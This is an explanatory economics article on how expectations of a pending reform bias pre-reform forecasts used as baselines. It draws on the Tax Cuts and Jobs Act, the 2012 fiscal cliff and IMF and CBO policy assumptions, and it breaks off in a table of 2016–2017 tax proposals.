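# Anticipation effects in pre-reform forecasts: when a forecast made before a policy change is free of expectations about it

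## Using a forecast as the no-reform baseline, and how an expected reform biases it

A pre-reform forecast is a prediction, published before a reform became law, of an outcome such as economic growth or business investment in a given year. Economists use the difference between the actual outcome and the forecast to estimate the reform's effect. If forecasters expected the reform, they may have already included part of its effect in their forecasts, and the difference then leaves that part out. This is called an anticipation effect, and it can make a reform's large effect appear small.

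Estimating a reform's effect means comparing the outcome after the reform with the no-reform baseline, B, which is the value the outcome would have taken if nobody had expected the reform and the legislature had never enacted it. Nobody can observe B. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *What Effects Did the 2001 to 2003 Tax Cuts Have on the Economy?* estimates that the revenue loss from the US tax cuts of 2001, 2002 and 2003 grew from 0.4% of GDP in 2001 to 1.6% in 2003. The cuts were large, but their effect on the economy is much harder to determine because nobody can observe how it would have performed without them.

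When a reform reaches only some people or places, an evaluator can use the rest as a baseline. For example, Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, cite a study that compared US counties where the government had paid for large factories with similar counties that neither had such a factory nor bordered a county that did. This method works only if the reform doesn't affect the comparison group, and a national tax reform rarely meets that condition. A corporate tax cut affects even "pass-throughs", the many American businesses that pay no corporate tax because their owners report the profits on their own returns. Furno (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, points out that the cut puts them at a disadvantage against the corporations they compete with. They lose business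 because of the reform, so their results don't show what would have happened without it.

A forecast avoids this problem because it uses the same economy's past and needs no group untouched by the reform. Celli and colleagues list three conditions for using one. There must be no anticipation, meaning that the pre-reform data show the outcome as it would have been without the reform. The process that generated the outcome must be stable, so that it would have continued unchanged had there been no reform. And the past must contain enough information to predict the outcome. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, consider a policy that affects everyone at once. They forecast each individual's outcome from that individual's own history, subtract the forecast from the actual outcome, and average the differences over individuals. They show that the forecasts need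 only be right on average for this method to work. Forecasters usually accept a little bias in exchange for smaller errors, but that approach is poorly suited to measuring an average effect.

Both teams construct their forecasts by applying a statistical rule to past data. An evaluator can instead use a published forecast by professional forecasters as the baseline. Because it was made before the outcome was known, the evaluator cannot adjust it to get a preferred result. The forecasters could also use recent information that a trend line misses, and their past errors are on record, which gives some idea of how wrong they tend to be. The drawback is that they can also take account of bills before Congress, which a trend line cannot.

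### The outcome-gap method and the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act

Economists have used published forecasts in this way to study the US Tax Cuts and Jobs Act (TCJA), which President Trump signed on 22 December 2017. The act permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. It also raised bonus depreciation, the share of the cost of new equipment that a firm may immediately deduct from its taxable profit, from 50% to 100%. This increase covered assets with a depreciable life of less than 20 years, and Congress scheduled the share to fall by 20 percentage points a year after 2022. Official estimates that Furno collects put the revenue cost of the rate cut at $357 billion over 2018–2020 and that of the bonus depreciation at $94 billion, while a new cap on interest deductions raised $46 billion. Among other changes, the act altered personal income tax, created a deduction for pass-through income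 and set new rules for foreign earnings. Most of it took effect in January 2018.

*U.S. Investment Since the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017* (Kopp, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) compares investment in 2018 with forecasts from the autumn of 2017. Furno extended the comparison to output, consumption, employment and corporate tax revenue. For most of these, he used summer 2017 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly panel that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. In the August round, 39 forecasters expected the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2018 (MBA NewsLink, *Forecasters*). This method attributes any growth above 2.4% to the reform. The outcome gap, G, is the actual outcome minus the forecast.

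Furno writes the reasoning down as an equation:

y(t+h) = E[ y(t+h) | I⁻(t) ] + β(h) · Δτ(t+j) + ε(t+h)

On the left is the outcome h periods after the forecast date t. The first term on the right is the forecast, given the information I⁻(t) that forecasters had at that date, with corporate tax rates left out. Next comes the effect of the reform: Δτ is the change in the tax rate, which happens j periods after the forecast and no later than the outcome, and β(h) is what a change in the rate does to the outcome. The last term, ε, holds every other surprise. Move the forecast to the left-hand side and what remains on the right is the reform's effect plus the surprises. (From here on, β stands for the whole effect of the reform on the outcome, in percentage points.)

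That becomes an estimate under three assumptions. The first is that forecasters are unbiased, so their errors would average zero without the reform. The second is that other shocks average out, which in Furno's set-up follows from the first. The third is that nobody anticipated the tax change.

Surprises may well cancel over many years of forecasts, but an evaluator of the TCJA has one reform, in one country, with one draw of ε. Botosaru and colleagues can average over thousands of people, but even their method fails if an unforeseeable shock hits all of them at once. For a national economy, every shock is of that kind. In February 2018, a budget act raised government spending, and Kopp and colleagues note that their gap includes its effects along with those of the tax law. Oil prices also rose that year. To account for such shocks, Furno draws bands around the forecast as wide as forecasters'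 errors in earlier years. Kopp and colleagues make a rough check for worldwide shocks by repeating their comparison for other advanced economies, where investment came in at or below forecast, but this doesn't address shocks confined to the United States.

This kind of noise doesn't push forecasts in a consistent direction, and its usual size is on record, but anticipation can bias them. The equation uses a forecast based on I⁻(t), the information with corporate tax rates left out, whereas real forecasters use everything they know. In August 2017, the SPF panel knew that the president and the congressional majority had promised to cut corporate taxes. Its published forecast equals the one in the equation only if the panel gave those promises no weight.

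### How an expected reform gets into the gap

Suppose a forecaster sees two possible futures. In one, the reform takes effect in time to move the outcome, and she gives this a probability p. In the other it does not. She believes the reform would change the outcome by b, the believed effect, which may or may not be close to the true effect β. So she expects B + b if the reform comes and B if it does not. If she publishes the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, her forecast is

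F = p(B + b) + (1 − p)B = B + p·b

The extra piece, p·b, is the contamination. Now the reform passes and has its true effect, so the outcome is B + β, give or take the surprises ε. Subtract the forecast and B drops out:

G = β − p·b + ε

Apart from noise, β = G + p·b. The evaluator has G, so to get β she must add p·b, the expected reform effect the forecaster had already included.

Suppose growth would be 2.0% without the reform, and the reform raises it by 0.8 points to 2.8%. A forecaster gives the reform a 30% chance of happening. If she thinks it would add only 0.4 points, she forecasts 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.12%, and the gap between actual growth and her forecast is 0.68 points. If she correctly expects it to add 0.8 points, she forecasts 2.24% and the gap falls to 0.56, further from the reform's true effect, so her forecast is a worse baseline because she understands the reform better.

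| Enactment probability p | Believed effect b | Forecast F | Outcome | Gap G | True effect β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.12 | 2.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.90 | 2.80 | −0.10 | 0.80 |

When b equals β, the gap is (1 − p)β, so a 30% chance of enactment removes 30% of the effect. When b is smaller than β, the loss is smaller. It is 15% in the second row, and it is zero if the forecaster is certain of the reform but expects it to do nothing. In the last row, the forecaster was nearly sure of the reform and expected too much of it, so p·b is larger than β. Growth falls short of her forecast, the gap is negative, and an evaluator who trusts it concludes that a helpful reform did harm. This can happen only if b exceeds β, since p cannot be more than one. If a forecaster expects a helpful reform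 to do harm, b is negative, her forecast lies below B, and the gap overstates the effect.

Dividing the gap by (1 − p) corrects it only when b equals β. In the second row, this gives 0.68 / 0.7, or about 0.97, which is further above the true value than the raw gap of 0.68 is below it.

The size of b depends on what the forecaster assumes, including what she expects the central bank to do. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for December 2016, the month after Trump's election, report that the staff had just added looser fiscal policy to their forecast. Their growth forecast rose only slightly, because they also assumed higher long-term interest rates and a stronger dollar, which offset much of the stimulus. In effect, they set p at one and still arrived at a small b. The reform they assumed also differed from the TCJA. Federal Reserve staff briefing charts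 for the same meeting list a personal income tax cut worth 1% of GDP, whereas the centrepiece of the TCJA was a corporate tax cut. An evaluator who wants to add back p·b therefore needs the believed effect of the package the forecaster imagined, which may not look much like the law that passed.

A good forecasting record is no evidence that a forecast is a clean baseline, which is a problem for the assumptions in the previous section. If the forecaster who got both the odds and the effect right faced the same situation many times, growth would beat her forecast by 0.56 in the three cases in ten where the reform passed and fall short by 0.24 in the rest. These errors average to zero, so her forecasts are unbiased, and this is because she allowed for the reform. But an evaluator of the reform looks only at the cases where it passed. If anything, forecasters with good records are the most likely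 to have given a pending reform its due weight.

Financial economists have known about this problem for decades, since share prices react to news before it is official. Malatesta and Thompson (1985), in *Partially anticipated events*, modelled it for company takeovers. In research on policy announcements it is usually called attenuation bias. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* (2024) explains that prices have already responded to the expected part of the news, so a study that fails to separate out that part finds too small an effect. Borochin, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events*, apply the idea to the TCJA. In their model, the share price before the event is an average of the price with the law and the price without it, weighted by the probability of each. If the law has probability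 p of passing and would raise the price by a proportion β, the price jumps by (1 − p)β / (1 + p·β) on the day it passes. For the TCJA a month before passage, they estimate an effect of 12.36% and a probability of 95%, which imply a jump of about 0.55%. An ordinary event study gives an estimate of 0.68%.

In the share-price model of Borochin and colleagues, investors know what the law would do to each firm, so b equals β by construction and only p is unknown. A growth forecaster may misjudge the reform's effect, so an evaluator has to find both b and p. Borochin and colleagues note that a small measured effect can mean either that the event mattered little or that investors largely anticipated it, and the jump alone is not enough to distinguish them. A small G is ambiguous in the same way.

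Their simulations also show that anticipation shrinks the effect left to measure but not the noise. When the event is almost a complete surprise, with p at 1%, the correlation between each firm's measured gain and its true gain is 0.89. When p is 96%, the correlation is 0.2, and the ranking of winners and losers is mostly chance. An evaluator who compares outcome gaps across industries or types of investment runs the same risk, even if she is not interested in the overall size of the effect.

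### A probability needs a deadline

In the formula, p should be the chance that the reform is enacted in time to affect the year being forecast, not the chance that it passes at all. A tax cut that becomes law in December 2018 does almost nothing for growth in 2018, however confidently forecasters expected it.

Surveys and betting markets can give very different measures of how strongly a reform was expected. In a survey that NABE (2017), the US association of business economists, ran between 24 August and 7 September, 73% of its 47 forecasters expected corporate tax reform before the end of 2018. For the same summer, Furno takes a probability of around 30% from a betting market. Part of the gap may come from the questions. The survey figure is the share of forecasters who thought the reform more likely than not, which is not a probability. The survey's deadline was also the end of the year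 whose growth they were predicting, so a forecaster could expect the reform and still leave her 2018 growth forecast unchanged.

Suppose a forecaster gives the reform a 30% chance of becoming law by January 2018, a 20% chance of passing around midsummer and a 20% chance of passing in December, for a total of 70% by the end of the year. She thinks it would add 0.8 points to 2018 growth if passed by January, 0.3 if passed around midsummer and nothing if passed in December. (These numbers are invented too.) The expected reform then adds 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30 points to her forecast. An evaluator who corrected for this by multiplying the total 70% by 0.8 would add 0.56 points to the estimated effect of the reform, nearly twice the correct amount, and so credit the reform with growth it did not cause.

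By the same logic, contamination varies across the years of a single forecast. NABE also asked how much possible changes in federal fiscal policy would affect growth. The median answer was zero for 2017 and a quarter of a point for 2018. The panel had the same politics in view for both years, and the only difference was how much time a new law would have to work. (The quarter-point covers spending plans as well as taxes, and the published summary leaves open whether panellists had already discounted it for the chance that nothing would pass. If they had, it is p·b. If not, it is closer to b.)

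The period a law can affect sometimes begins before the law is signed. Congress made the TCJA's full deduction for new equipment retroactive to September 2017, so the law could have affected even the last quarter of 2017, which was nearly over when the president signed it.

### Mean and median

Most published forecasts that evaluators use are summaries of a panel, and the method of summary affects how much anticipation they contain. The mean includes the average of p·b over all the forecasters, so a few who expect a big reform soon will raise it in proportion. The median is the middle forecast, and it reflects what the forecasters near the middle believed.

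If everyone on the panel publishes a probability-weighted average and holds similar views, the mean and median coincide, and it hardly matters which one the evaluator uses. But many forecasters instead describe the single future they think most likely. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, for example, are instructed to project the "most likely outcomes". A forecaster who does this leaves the reform out entirely if she gives it a 30% chance and includes its full effect if she gives it a 60% chance.

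A hypothetical panel of 40 such forecasters agrees that growth will be 2.0% without the reform and 2.8% with it. If 12 of them expect the reform, the mean forecast is 2.24% and the median is 2.0%, which is an unbiased baseline. If 24 expect it, the mean is 2.48% and the median is 2.8%. When the reform happens and growth is 2.8%, an evaluator who uses that median finds no effect. The median is therefore a better baseline than the mean when fewer than half the forecasters expect the reform, but a much worse one when more than half do. Near-even splits do occur, as in December 2016, when about half of the Federal Reserve's committee members built more expansionary fiscal policy into their forecasts.

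In real panels, forecasters also disagree about B. If that disagreement is large relative to b, the two groups' forecasts overlap and the median rises almost as smoothly as the mean. The concern is greatest when the reform is large and forecasters largely agree on everything else.

Furno uses the SPF median, which the Philadelphia Fed also highlights. Mboup and Wurtzel (2018), in *Battle of the Forecasts*, explain that the median is preferred because, with about 40 forecasters, one extreme number or typing error can move the mean. They also tested which measure predicts better in 420 comparisons over different variables, horizons and periods. The mean predicted better in 69 and the median in 25, nearly always by a trivial margin, and the rest showed no significant difference. These results do not show that the choice is harmless here, because they describe decades of mostly ordinary quarters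 in which no single bill divided the panel. They also found that the mean and median differ more at longer horizons, and a forecast made well before a reform almost always has a long horizon.

### Forecasters who expect a reform, and firms that do

So far we have discussed forecaster anticipation, in which the forecaster's expectation of a reform changes the published forecast but not the economy. Behavioural anticipation occurs when firms, households or markets change what they do because they expect the reform. For example, a company that hears of a coming tax cut may delay selling an asset until the rate falls, or buy equipment sooner, while deductions are still worth more. These responses change the economy and therefore the data.

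The formula G = β − p·b leaves this out because it assumes the forecaster starts from B. If firms postpone investment in 2017, forecasters see a weak year and may extrapolate it, making their 2018 forecast too low. When the postponed projects go ahead, they are included in the gap as if they were new investment, so the gap overstates the reform's effect. If firms bring investment forward, the forecast may be too high and the gap too small. The direction of the error depends on the reform and on who is reacting to it, and adding back p·b corrects neither error.

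The two kinds are easy to confuse because almost every paper in this field assumes "no anticipation", but the term has different meanings. Celli and colleagues use it as a condition on behaviour, requiring outcomes before the reform to be what they would have been without it. They need only this condition because their forecasts come from a statistical rule. Furno is chiefly concerned with whether the forecasters' numbers already reflected expectations of the reform. Someone who uses a published forecast as the baseline needs both conditions to hold.

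A forecaster can keep out the first kind and still let in the second. Most forecasting models take interest rates, share prices and the exchange rate from the markets. All three rose after the November 2016 election, and investors told the Federal Reserve that the main reason was their new expectations about government spending and taxes. A forecaster who assumed no change in tax law that December, but used current share prices and bond yields, still included other people's expectations of a tax cut in her forecast.

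When people react to a reform early, Celli and colleagues advise ending the pre-reform period at the last point when people could not yet have responded. For the TCJA, this suggests a cutoff before the 2016 election, at least for financial markets, more than a year before the law passed.

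## What each forecaster assumes about pending policy

Many forecasters publish the tax and spending policy they assumed, so an evaluator can often look up how much of a reform was already in a forecast. The relevant assumption is the published one, even if the forecasters privately expected something else. For example, an agency may have to leave out a bill that all its economists expect to pass, and then the enactment probability p in its forecast is zero.

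Some forecasters have more freedom than others to choose what they assume about pending policy. The law sets the assumption for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget forecasts for the US Congress, and for its British counterpart, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which forecasts growth for nearly every country, follows its own convention, which it can set aside. Banks, consultancies, survey panellists and central bankers use their own judgement.

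### Forecasters bound by law

CBO's *How the Expiring Individual Income Tax Provisions in the 2017 Tax Act* (2024) explains that the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires the agency to assume that tax and spending laws will generally stay as they are. A forecast made on this assumption is called a current-law forecast. There are some exceptions; for instance, CBO must assume that many large spending programmes continue past their expiry dates.

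Under this rule, CBO leaves out a bill still before Congress because it is not yet law. Its 2017 forecasts therefore contain no allowance for the TCJA, however likely the act looked by the autumn. In *CBO's Estimates of the 2017 Tax Act*, CBO's director, Swagel (2025), says the first projections that fully reflected the act came in April 2018, nearly four months after the president signed it.

The OBR, by contrast, counts a measure as policy once ministers have announced it, even if Parliament has not yet passed it. Under the 2011 act that created it, the OBR must base its forecasts on the government's current policies and may not consider alternatives. In March 2021, for example, the British finance minister announced that corporation tax would rise from 19% to 25% in 2023. The OBR included the rise in the forecast it published that day, about three months before the rise became law. An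 evaluator who chose that forecast because it predates the law would have a baseline with p equal to one. For a British reform, the last clean OBR forecast is the one before the announcement, and it is clean even if newspapers had been predicting the measure for weeks.

The OBR must also assume that the government will carry out its stated plans, even when few others expect it to. For more than a decade, British governments planned each year to raise fuel duty in line with inflation and then froze it. The OBR had to include the revenue from each planned rise in its forecast, so each freeze appeared as a new tax cut relative to that forecast, even though the rate drivers paid had not changed.

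### The fiscal cliff of 2012

CBO has the same difficulty with laws that have an expiry date, and the largest example came at the end of 2012. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 and a temporary payroll tax cut were about to expire, and automatic spending cuts were about to begin, a combination commentators called the fiscal cliff. CBO had to assume that all of this would happen, and in August 2012 it projected that the economy would shrink by 0.5% between the end of 2012 and the end of 2013 and that unemployment would climb to about 9%.

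Few private forecasters expected Congress to allow the tightening. The Survey of Professional Forecasters panel that month predicted growth of about 2% for 2013. The panel compared whole years and CBO compared fourth quarters, but that explains little of the gap between their forecasts. In an alternative scenario where Congress cancelled most of the tightening, CBO projected growth of 1.7%, close to the panel's figure. The forecasts differed mainly because they assumed different policies.

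On 1 January 2013, Congress passed a deal that kept most of the income tax cuts, let the payroll tax cut lapse and postponed the automatic spending cuts by two months. The economy grew by between 2.5% and 3% over the four quarters of 2013, depending on the vintage of the data, so the gap between actual growth and CBO's forecast is three points or more. Growth was about 2% by the panel's measure, and the gap from the panel's forecast is close to zero.

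CBO's forecast is a much better baseline than the panel's for estimating the effect of the deal relative to the cliff. The panel had mostly assumed a deal, so subtracting its forecast from the outcome removes nearly all of the deal's effect. But the gap between the outcome and CBO's forecast is not a good estimate either. CBO's two scenarios differ by 2.2 points, and its alternative scenario cancelled more of the tightening than Congress did, so by CBO's estimates the deal's effect should be less than 2.2 points. At least a point of the gap must then come from something else, unless CBO badly underestimated the cliff's effect.

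### The 2025 expiry of the TCJA's tax cuts

The TCJA created a second cliff, because Congress made most of its personal income tax changes temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Provisions of P.L. 115-97 (the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act)* (2025) lists the provisions due to end in 2025, including lower tax rates, changes to the standard deduction and the child credit, and the deduction for pass-through businesses.

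CBO again had to assume that the provisions would expire. In December 2024, it warned that this assumption made its forecast hard to compare with others, because outside forecasters would most likely allow for some probability of an extension. It therefore calculated how the expiry affected its February 2024 projections by comparing them with a scenario in which Congress extended the provisions permanently.

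The expiry greatly affects the budget but has little effect on GDP. It raises tax rates on work, so people work less, and potential hours settle about 0.45% lower. It also shrinks deficits by $3.7 trillion over 2025–2034, which leaves more saving for private investment. These effects nearly cancel, leaving GDP 0.1% lower on average over the decade. The losses come in the early years, when households have less to spend, and by 2034 GDP is slightly higher than it would have been with an extension. An evaluator who measured the effect of extending the tax cuts this way can therefore expect its sign to change with the horizon.

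In July 2025, Congress passed a law that extended many of the provisions. The gap between later outcomes and CBO's January 2025 baseline measures, at best, the effect of that law compared with a tax rise in January 2026. Legislators need this comparison to work out what the extension costs. It is less suited to studying how households responded, because their tax rates in 2026 were much the same as in 2025. A household that had always counted on an extension would have had little reason to change its behaviour when the law passed.

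A private forecaster who put the chance of an extension at 90%, and agreed with CBO that it would raise GDP by 0.1%, would already have built 90% of that effect into the forecast. If the extension passed, the gap between the forecast and actual GDP would include only the remaining 10%, or 0.01% of GDP, which is too small to detect. But even the full 0.1% is far smaller than an ordinary forecast error, so the choice of baseline hardly matters for GDP.

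The law was also only one of several policy changes that year. Swagel lists higher tariffs and lower immigration among the developments since January 2025 that CBO still had to build into its projections. The law raises output relative to the January baseline, while tariffs and slower population growth reduce it. The law also lowers revenue, while tariffs raise it. A raw difference from the January baseline combines all these effects, so GDP could easily be below the baseline even if the extension helped. Swagel expects the effects of individual policies to be difficult to isolate.

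CBO's economists also assume that if the tax cuts expired, some people would cut their hours in 2026, as soon as taxes rose. Others would carry on as before until 2027 or 2028, either because they did not understand the change or because they expected Congress to restore the tax cuts retroactively. By law, CBO may not anticipate the extension, but it can forecast that some workers will, so its current-law forecast includes a little behavioural anticipation even though p is otherwise zero.

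### The IMF changes its assumption in 2017

The IMF's April 2017 *World Economic Outlook* states in its front matter that the forecasts assume governments will maintain their "established policies", and refers readers to a box in the appendix for the assumptions about particular countries. The forecast for the United States included a large tax cut, which an evaluator who read only the general rule would have missed.

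The IMF had added it in January 2017, the month of Trump's inauguration, basing its forecast on a "changing policy mix" under the new administration. Its chief economist, Maurice Obstfeld, told reporters that the specifics of future legislation remained unclear, according to Euronews' *IMF boosts US growth forecasts, keeps global growth prediction unchanged* (2017). In the April chapter, the IMF assumed that personal and corporate tax cuts of about equal size would widen the federal deficit by 2% of GDP by 2019, with most of the effect in 2018 and 2019. It assumed no change in infrastructure spending. It forecast US growth of 2.3% in 2017 and 2.5% in 2018.

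A footnote describes this as the scenario that staff considered most likely among a wide range. The IMF had therefore included the tax cuts in full rather than weighting them by their probability, so p in the published forecast was one, although nobody at the IMF could have been certain that the cuts would pass.

The assumption also affected forecasts with no obvious connection to American taxes. IMF staff expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by 1.25 percentage points in 2018, partly because of the larger deficit. They cited hopes of US fiscal easing as one reason metals prices would rise, and their euro area forecast allowed for "beneficial spillovers" from the stimulus. This matters for anyone who uses other countries to check for worldwide shocks, as Kopp and colleagues did for investment. If the forecasts for those countries also assume an American tax cut, they are contaminated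 too, though presumably less.

On 27 June, the IMF (2017) removed the stimulus. Alejandro Werner, who ran its Western Hemisphere department, told a press briefing that the forecast would now rest on unchanged policies. The growth forecast fell to 2.1% for both 2017 and 2018, and Werner attributed the reduction to the change of assumption. (In IMF's *A Firming Recovery*, the update published in July, staff also blamed a weak first quarter for part of the 2017 cut, but named fiscal policy as the major factor, especially for 2018.)

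The IMF still considered tax reform possible when it stopped assuming it in the forecast. When a journalist asked Werner why he thought the administration's timetable too optimistic, he replied that he was not ruling out legislation within months. Nigel Chalk, who led the IMF's team for the United States, fully expected a proposal before the end of the year. But the president's budget combined a tax reform that would leave revenue unchanged with deep spending cuts. Congress might pass something that slowed the economy, or it might drop the spending cuts, lower taxes and speed up growth. Because there were risks on both sides, staff chose current policy as the middle course. The p in the forecast went from one to zero in two months, while the staff's own estimate of the chances of a tax reform may have changed much less.

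At the same briefing, Chalk said that the new forecast did include a revenue-neutral tax reform. But the IMF's *United States 2017 Article IV Consultation* (2017), the staff report from the same round of talks, states that the forecast includes neither tax reform nor the proposed spending cuts. The report deserves more trust because staff completed it after the briefing and Chalk approved it. The difference probably matters little for GDP, since a revenue-neutral reform gives households and firms as a whole no extra money to spend. It could matter more for private investment, which staff expected to grow by 3.9% in 2018, because even a revenue-neutral reform can change which investments are worth making.

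In its October outlook, the IMF (2017) still assumed unchanged policies but raised its forecast for 2018 growth from 2.1% to 2.3%. Asked why the forecast left out the tax cuts, Obstfeld said that expectations about what would happen, and when, had varied a great deal since January, and that the IMF was now in "wait-and-see mode". He attributed the upgrade to strong data for the first half of the year and said that fiscal expectations played no part in it (*Transcript of the Press Conference on the Release of the October 2017*, 2017).

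The economy grew by about 2.9% in 2018, which gives these outcome gaps:

| IMF forecast | Assumed US tax policy | Forecast for 2018 growth (%) | Outcome gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Personal and corporate tax cuts | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| June and July 2017 | Unchanged | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| October 2017 | Unchanged | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Using the April forecast instead of the June forecast would halve the estimated effect, and almost all of the difference comes from the assumption about tax cuts. When IMF staff removed the tax cuts, the forecast fell by 0.4 points, so p·b in April was about 0.4. Adding this correction to the April gap gives 0.8, the same as the June gap.

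The gap fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in October. If Obstfeld was right, the IMF raised its forecast because it had learned over the summer that the economy was stronger than it had thought, for reasons unrelated to tax. The October forecast is then closer to the no-reform baseline than the June one, and the smaller gap is the better estimate, because a higher forecast is evidence of contamination only when the reform is the reason for the increase.

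Even so, the October forecast may not be entirely free of expectations about the policy change. IMF staff based it partly on "very supportive financial conditions" and strong business and consumer confidence. In April, they had written that the expected policy change had lifted financial markets and business confidence. Some of that optimism may have lasted until October, though probably not much. By July, the IMF was reporting that market expectations of stimulus had fallen, and the dollar, which had risen after the election, fell by about 7% between March and August.

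The IMF's figures also show why it is safer to measure the change in the forecast than to reconstruct it from the size of the assumed tax cut. Chalk put the stimulus at 2% of GDP in revenue over three years, which would raise the level of GDP by a total of 1%. The April report gives the fiscal impulse, a measure of stimulus that strips out the effects of the business cycle, as 1% of GDP, but the October report gives the April impulse as 1½%. Evaluators who multiplied the stimulus by a standard estimate of its effect per dollar could get answers that differ by a factor of two, depending on which figure they used. Using the 0.4-point cut in the growth forecast avoids this problem.

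After the TCJA passed, IMF staff raised their growth forecast for 2018 again, from 2.3% to 2.7%. The January 2018 update, *Brighter Prospects, Optimistic Markets, Challenges Ahead*, attributes the increase to stronger activity in 2017, higher demand from abroad and the tax law. All three push growth up, so the IMF expected the law itself to add at most about 0.4 points to 2018 growth. That is close to the effect it had expected from the package it assumed in the spring, though the two packages differed in content.

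The IMF's changes of assumption suggest where to find the policy assumptions in any institution's forecasts. The first place to look is the institution's general convention, but the chapter on the forecast, its footnotes and any country notes can override it. The next vintage is often even more informative, because forecasters who revise a number usually explain what they took out. Press briefings add detail about size and timing but are less reliable than the written report, as Chalk's remark shows.

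### Private forecasters

Private forecasters don't have to make any particular assumption about pending policy or publish the one they made, though some do publish it. Florida's National Economic Estimating Conference (2017) agrees on the national forecast behind the state's budget. On 12 July 2017, two weeks after the IMF removed the assumed stimulus from its forecast, the conference adopted the baseline of the consultancy IHS Markit. It noted that the baseline "heavily relies" on faster growth in 2018 as personal and corporate tax cuts and extra infrastructure spending took effect, and worried that this might prove too optimistic.

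The forecast put economic growth at 2.6% in each of the two fiscal years from July 2017. It had growth in consumer spending rising from 2.7% in the first year to 3.2% in the second, as households received the expected tax cuts. The baseline for consumption, as well as for GDP, therefore already includes expectations about the tax cuts.

The conference did not report how much growth the tax cuts added, so p·b is unknown, but the deficit figures in its tables suggest the timing and size of the cuts. In the July forecast, the federal deficit rises from $728 billion in the last quarter of 2017 to $828 billion in the first quarter of 2018, at annual rates. Growth is steady in the forecast, so the economic outlook does not explain the jump, which presumably reflects the start of the tax cuts. In the conference's February forecast, the deficit rises by $237 billion between the same two quarters.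 Over the spring, forecasters seem to have scaled back the tax cuts or spread them out, while still expecting them to begin at the start of 2018. A forecast's budget lines are worth checking in this way whenever its author does not state the policy assumption.

Brown and Pugliese (2017), economists at Wells Fargo Securities, wrote in *The Risk of a Stalled Fiscal Policy Agenda* on 31 July that they had assumed the same tax cuts all year: a cut of five percentage points in the corporate rate, partly paid for by a tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad, and personal tax cuts like those of 2001. Adding this package in February had raised their forecast for 2018 growth by 0.2 percentage points, and they would lower it by about the same amount if Congress passed nothing.

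An evaluator is unlikely to find p·b stated more directly than this. She should add 0.2 points to any gap she calculates from the Wells Fargo forecast. She does not need to know what chance Brown and Pugliese gave the package, because they included it in full and listed its failure as a risk. They assumed a much smaller corporate rate cut than the real one, but that does not affect this correction. They did mention that the final cuts might be larger, which could push growth above their forecast.

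IHS Markit and Wells Fargo each appear to have chosen one policy outcome and based their forecast on it. This fits poorly with CBO's description of outside forecasters, which says they allow for some probability of a change in the law. Among the forecasts available in July 2017 for the same year, an official one included no tax cut, Wells Fargo's included a small one, and IHS Markit's depended on one.

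A survey panel mixes such forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects each panellist's numbers without prescribing a tax policy, so its median reflects no single assumption. The stated assumptions of individual forecasters give a rough sense of scale. The package that the IMF assumed in spring added 0.4 percentage points to 2018 growth. Wells Fargo's added 0.2, close to the quarter of a point that the median NABE forecaster attributed to fiscal policy as a whole. If half the panel had included a package in that range and half had included none, the mean would be 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than if nobody had included one.

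### Federal Reserve officials and the tariffs of 2025

Each Federal Reserve official is also free to choose whether to include pending policy. In December 2024, a month after Trump won a second term on a promise of higher tariffs, members of the rate-setting committee submitted projections for the following years. The chair, Jerome Powell, told reporters that some members had included preliminary estimates of the new policies' effects, others said they had not, and some did not say either way. A number of officials had used "placeholder" assumptions, according to the minutes. Members had been similarly divided in December 2016 over whether to include tax cuts in their projections.

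The median projection for inflation in 2025 rose from 2.1% in September to 2.5% in December. Expected tariffs may explain part of the increase, because tariffs raise import prices. But recent inflation had also been higher than officials expected, which would have raised their projections without any change in trade policy. An evaluator can't separate the two causes using Powell's answer, because he didn't say how many officials were in each camp or how large an effect they had assumed.

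An evaluator of the 2025 tariffs who uses the December median as her baseline therefore has a forecast that already includes tariffs to an unknown extent. She also cannot assume that the officials expected the right tariffs, since those Trump announced the following April were far higher than most forecasters had expected. The IMF handled the same uncertainty that month by publishing several forecasts under different tariff assumptions. The Federal Reserve publishes only one median for each year and releases the individual projections without names or policy assumptions, so nobody outside the committee can recalculate the median using only the officials who left tariffs out.

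## What drafts and announcements reveal, and when

A forecaster who chooses her own assumptions can include only what she knows or guesses about a reform on the day of the forecast. An evaluator can reconstruct much of that knowledge from dated public documents. It helps to record five things separately: that a reform is coming, its direction, its size, its composition and its effective date.

News that a reform is coming raises p in the contamination p·b. The reform's direction determines the sign of b, and its size determines the magnitude. Its composition determines which outcomes it moves, since a personal tax cut and a corporate tax cut of equal cost affect different parts of the economy. Its effective date determines which year's forecast picks up the effect.

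The evaluator should take each entry from the document published at the time, because later accounts tend to describe early proposals in light of the law that eventually passed. She should then compare the entries' dates with the day the forecasters submitted their numbers, which can be a week or more before the forecast is published.

### The public record of the TCJA

House Republicans published a tax plan five months before the 2016 election, and six more documents followed before the president signed the law.

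| Date | Document | Corporate rate | Deduction for new investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | House Republican blueprint | 20% | Full cost at once, including buildings; no deduction for net interest |
| September 2016 | Trump campaign plan | 15% | Full cost at once for manufacturers that gave up deducting interest |
| 26 April 2017 | White House outline | 15% | Not mentioned |
| 27 July 2017 | Joint statement by the White House and congressional leaders | No figure | Promised in general terms |
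| 27 September 2017 | Joint framework | 20% | Full cost at once for at least five years, excluding buildings |
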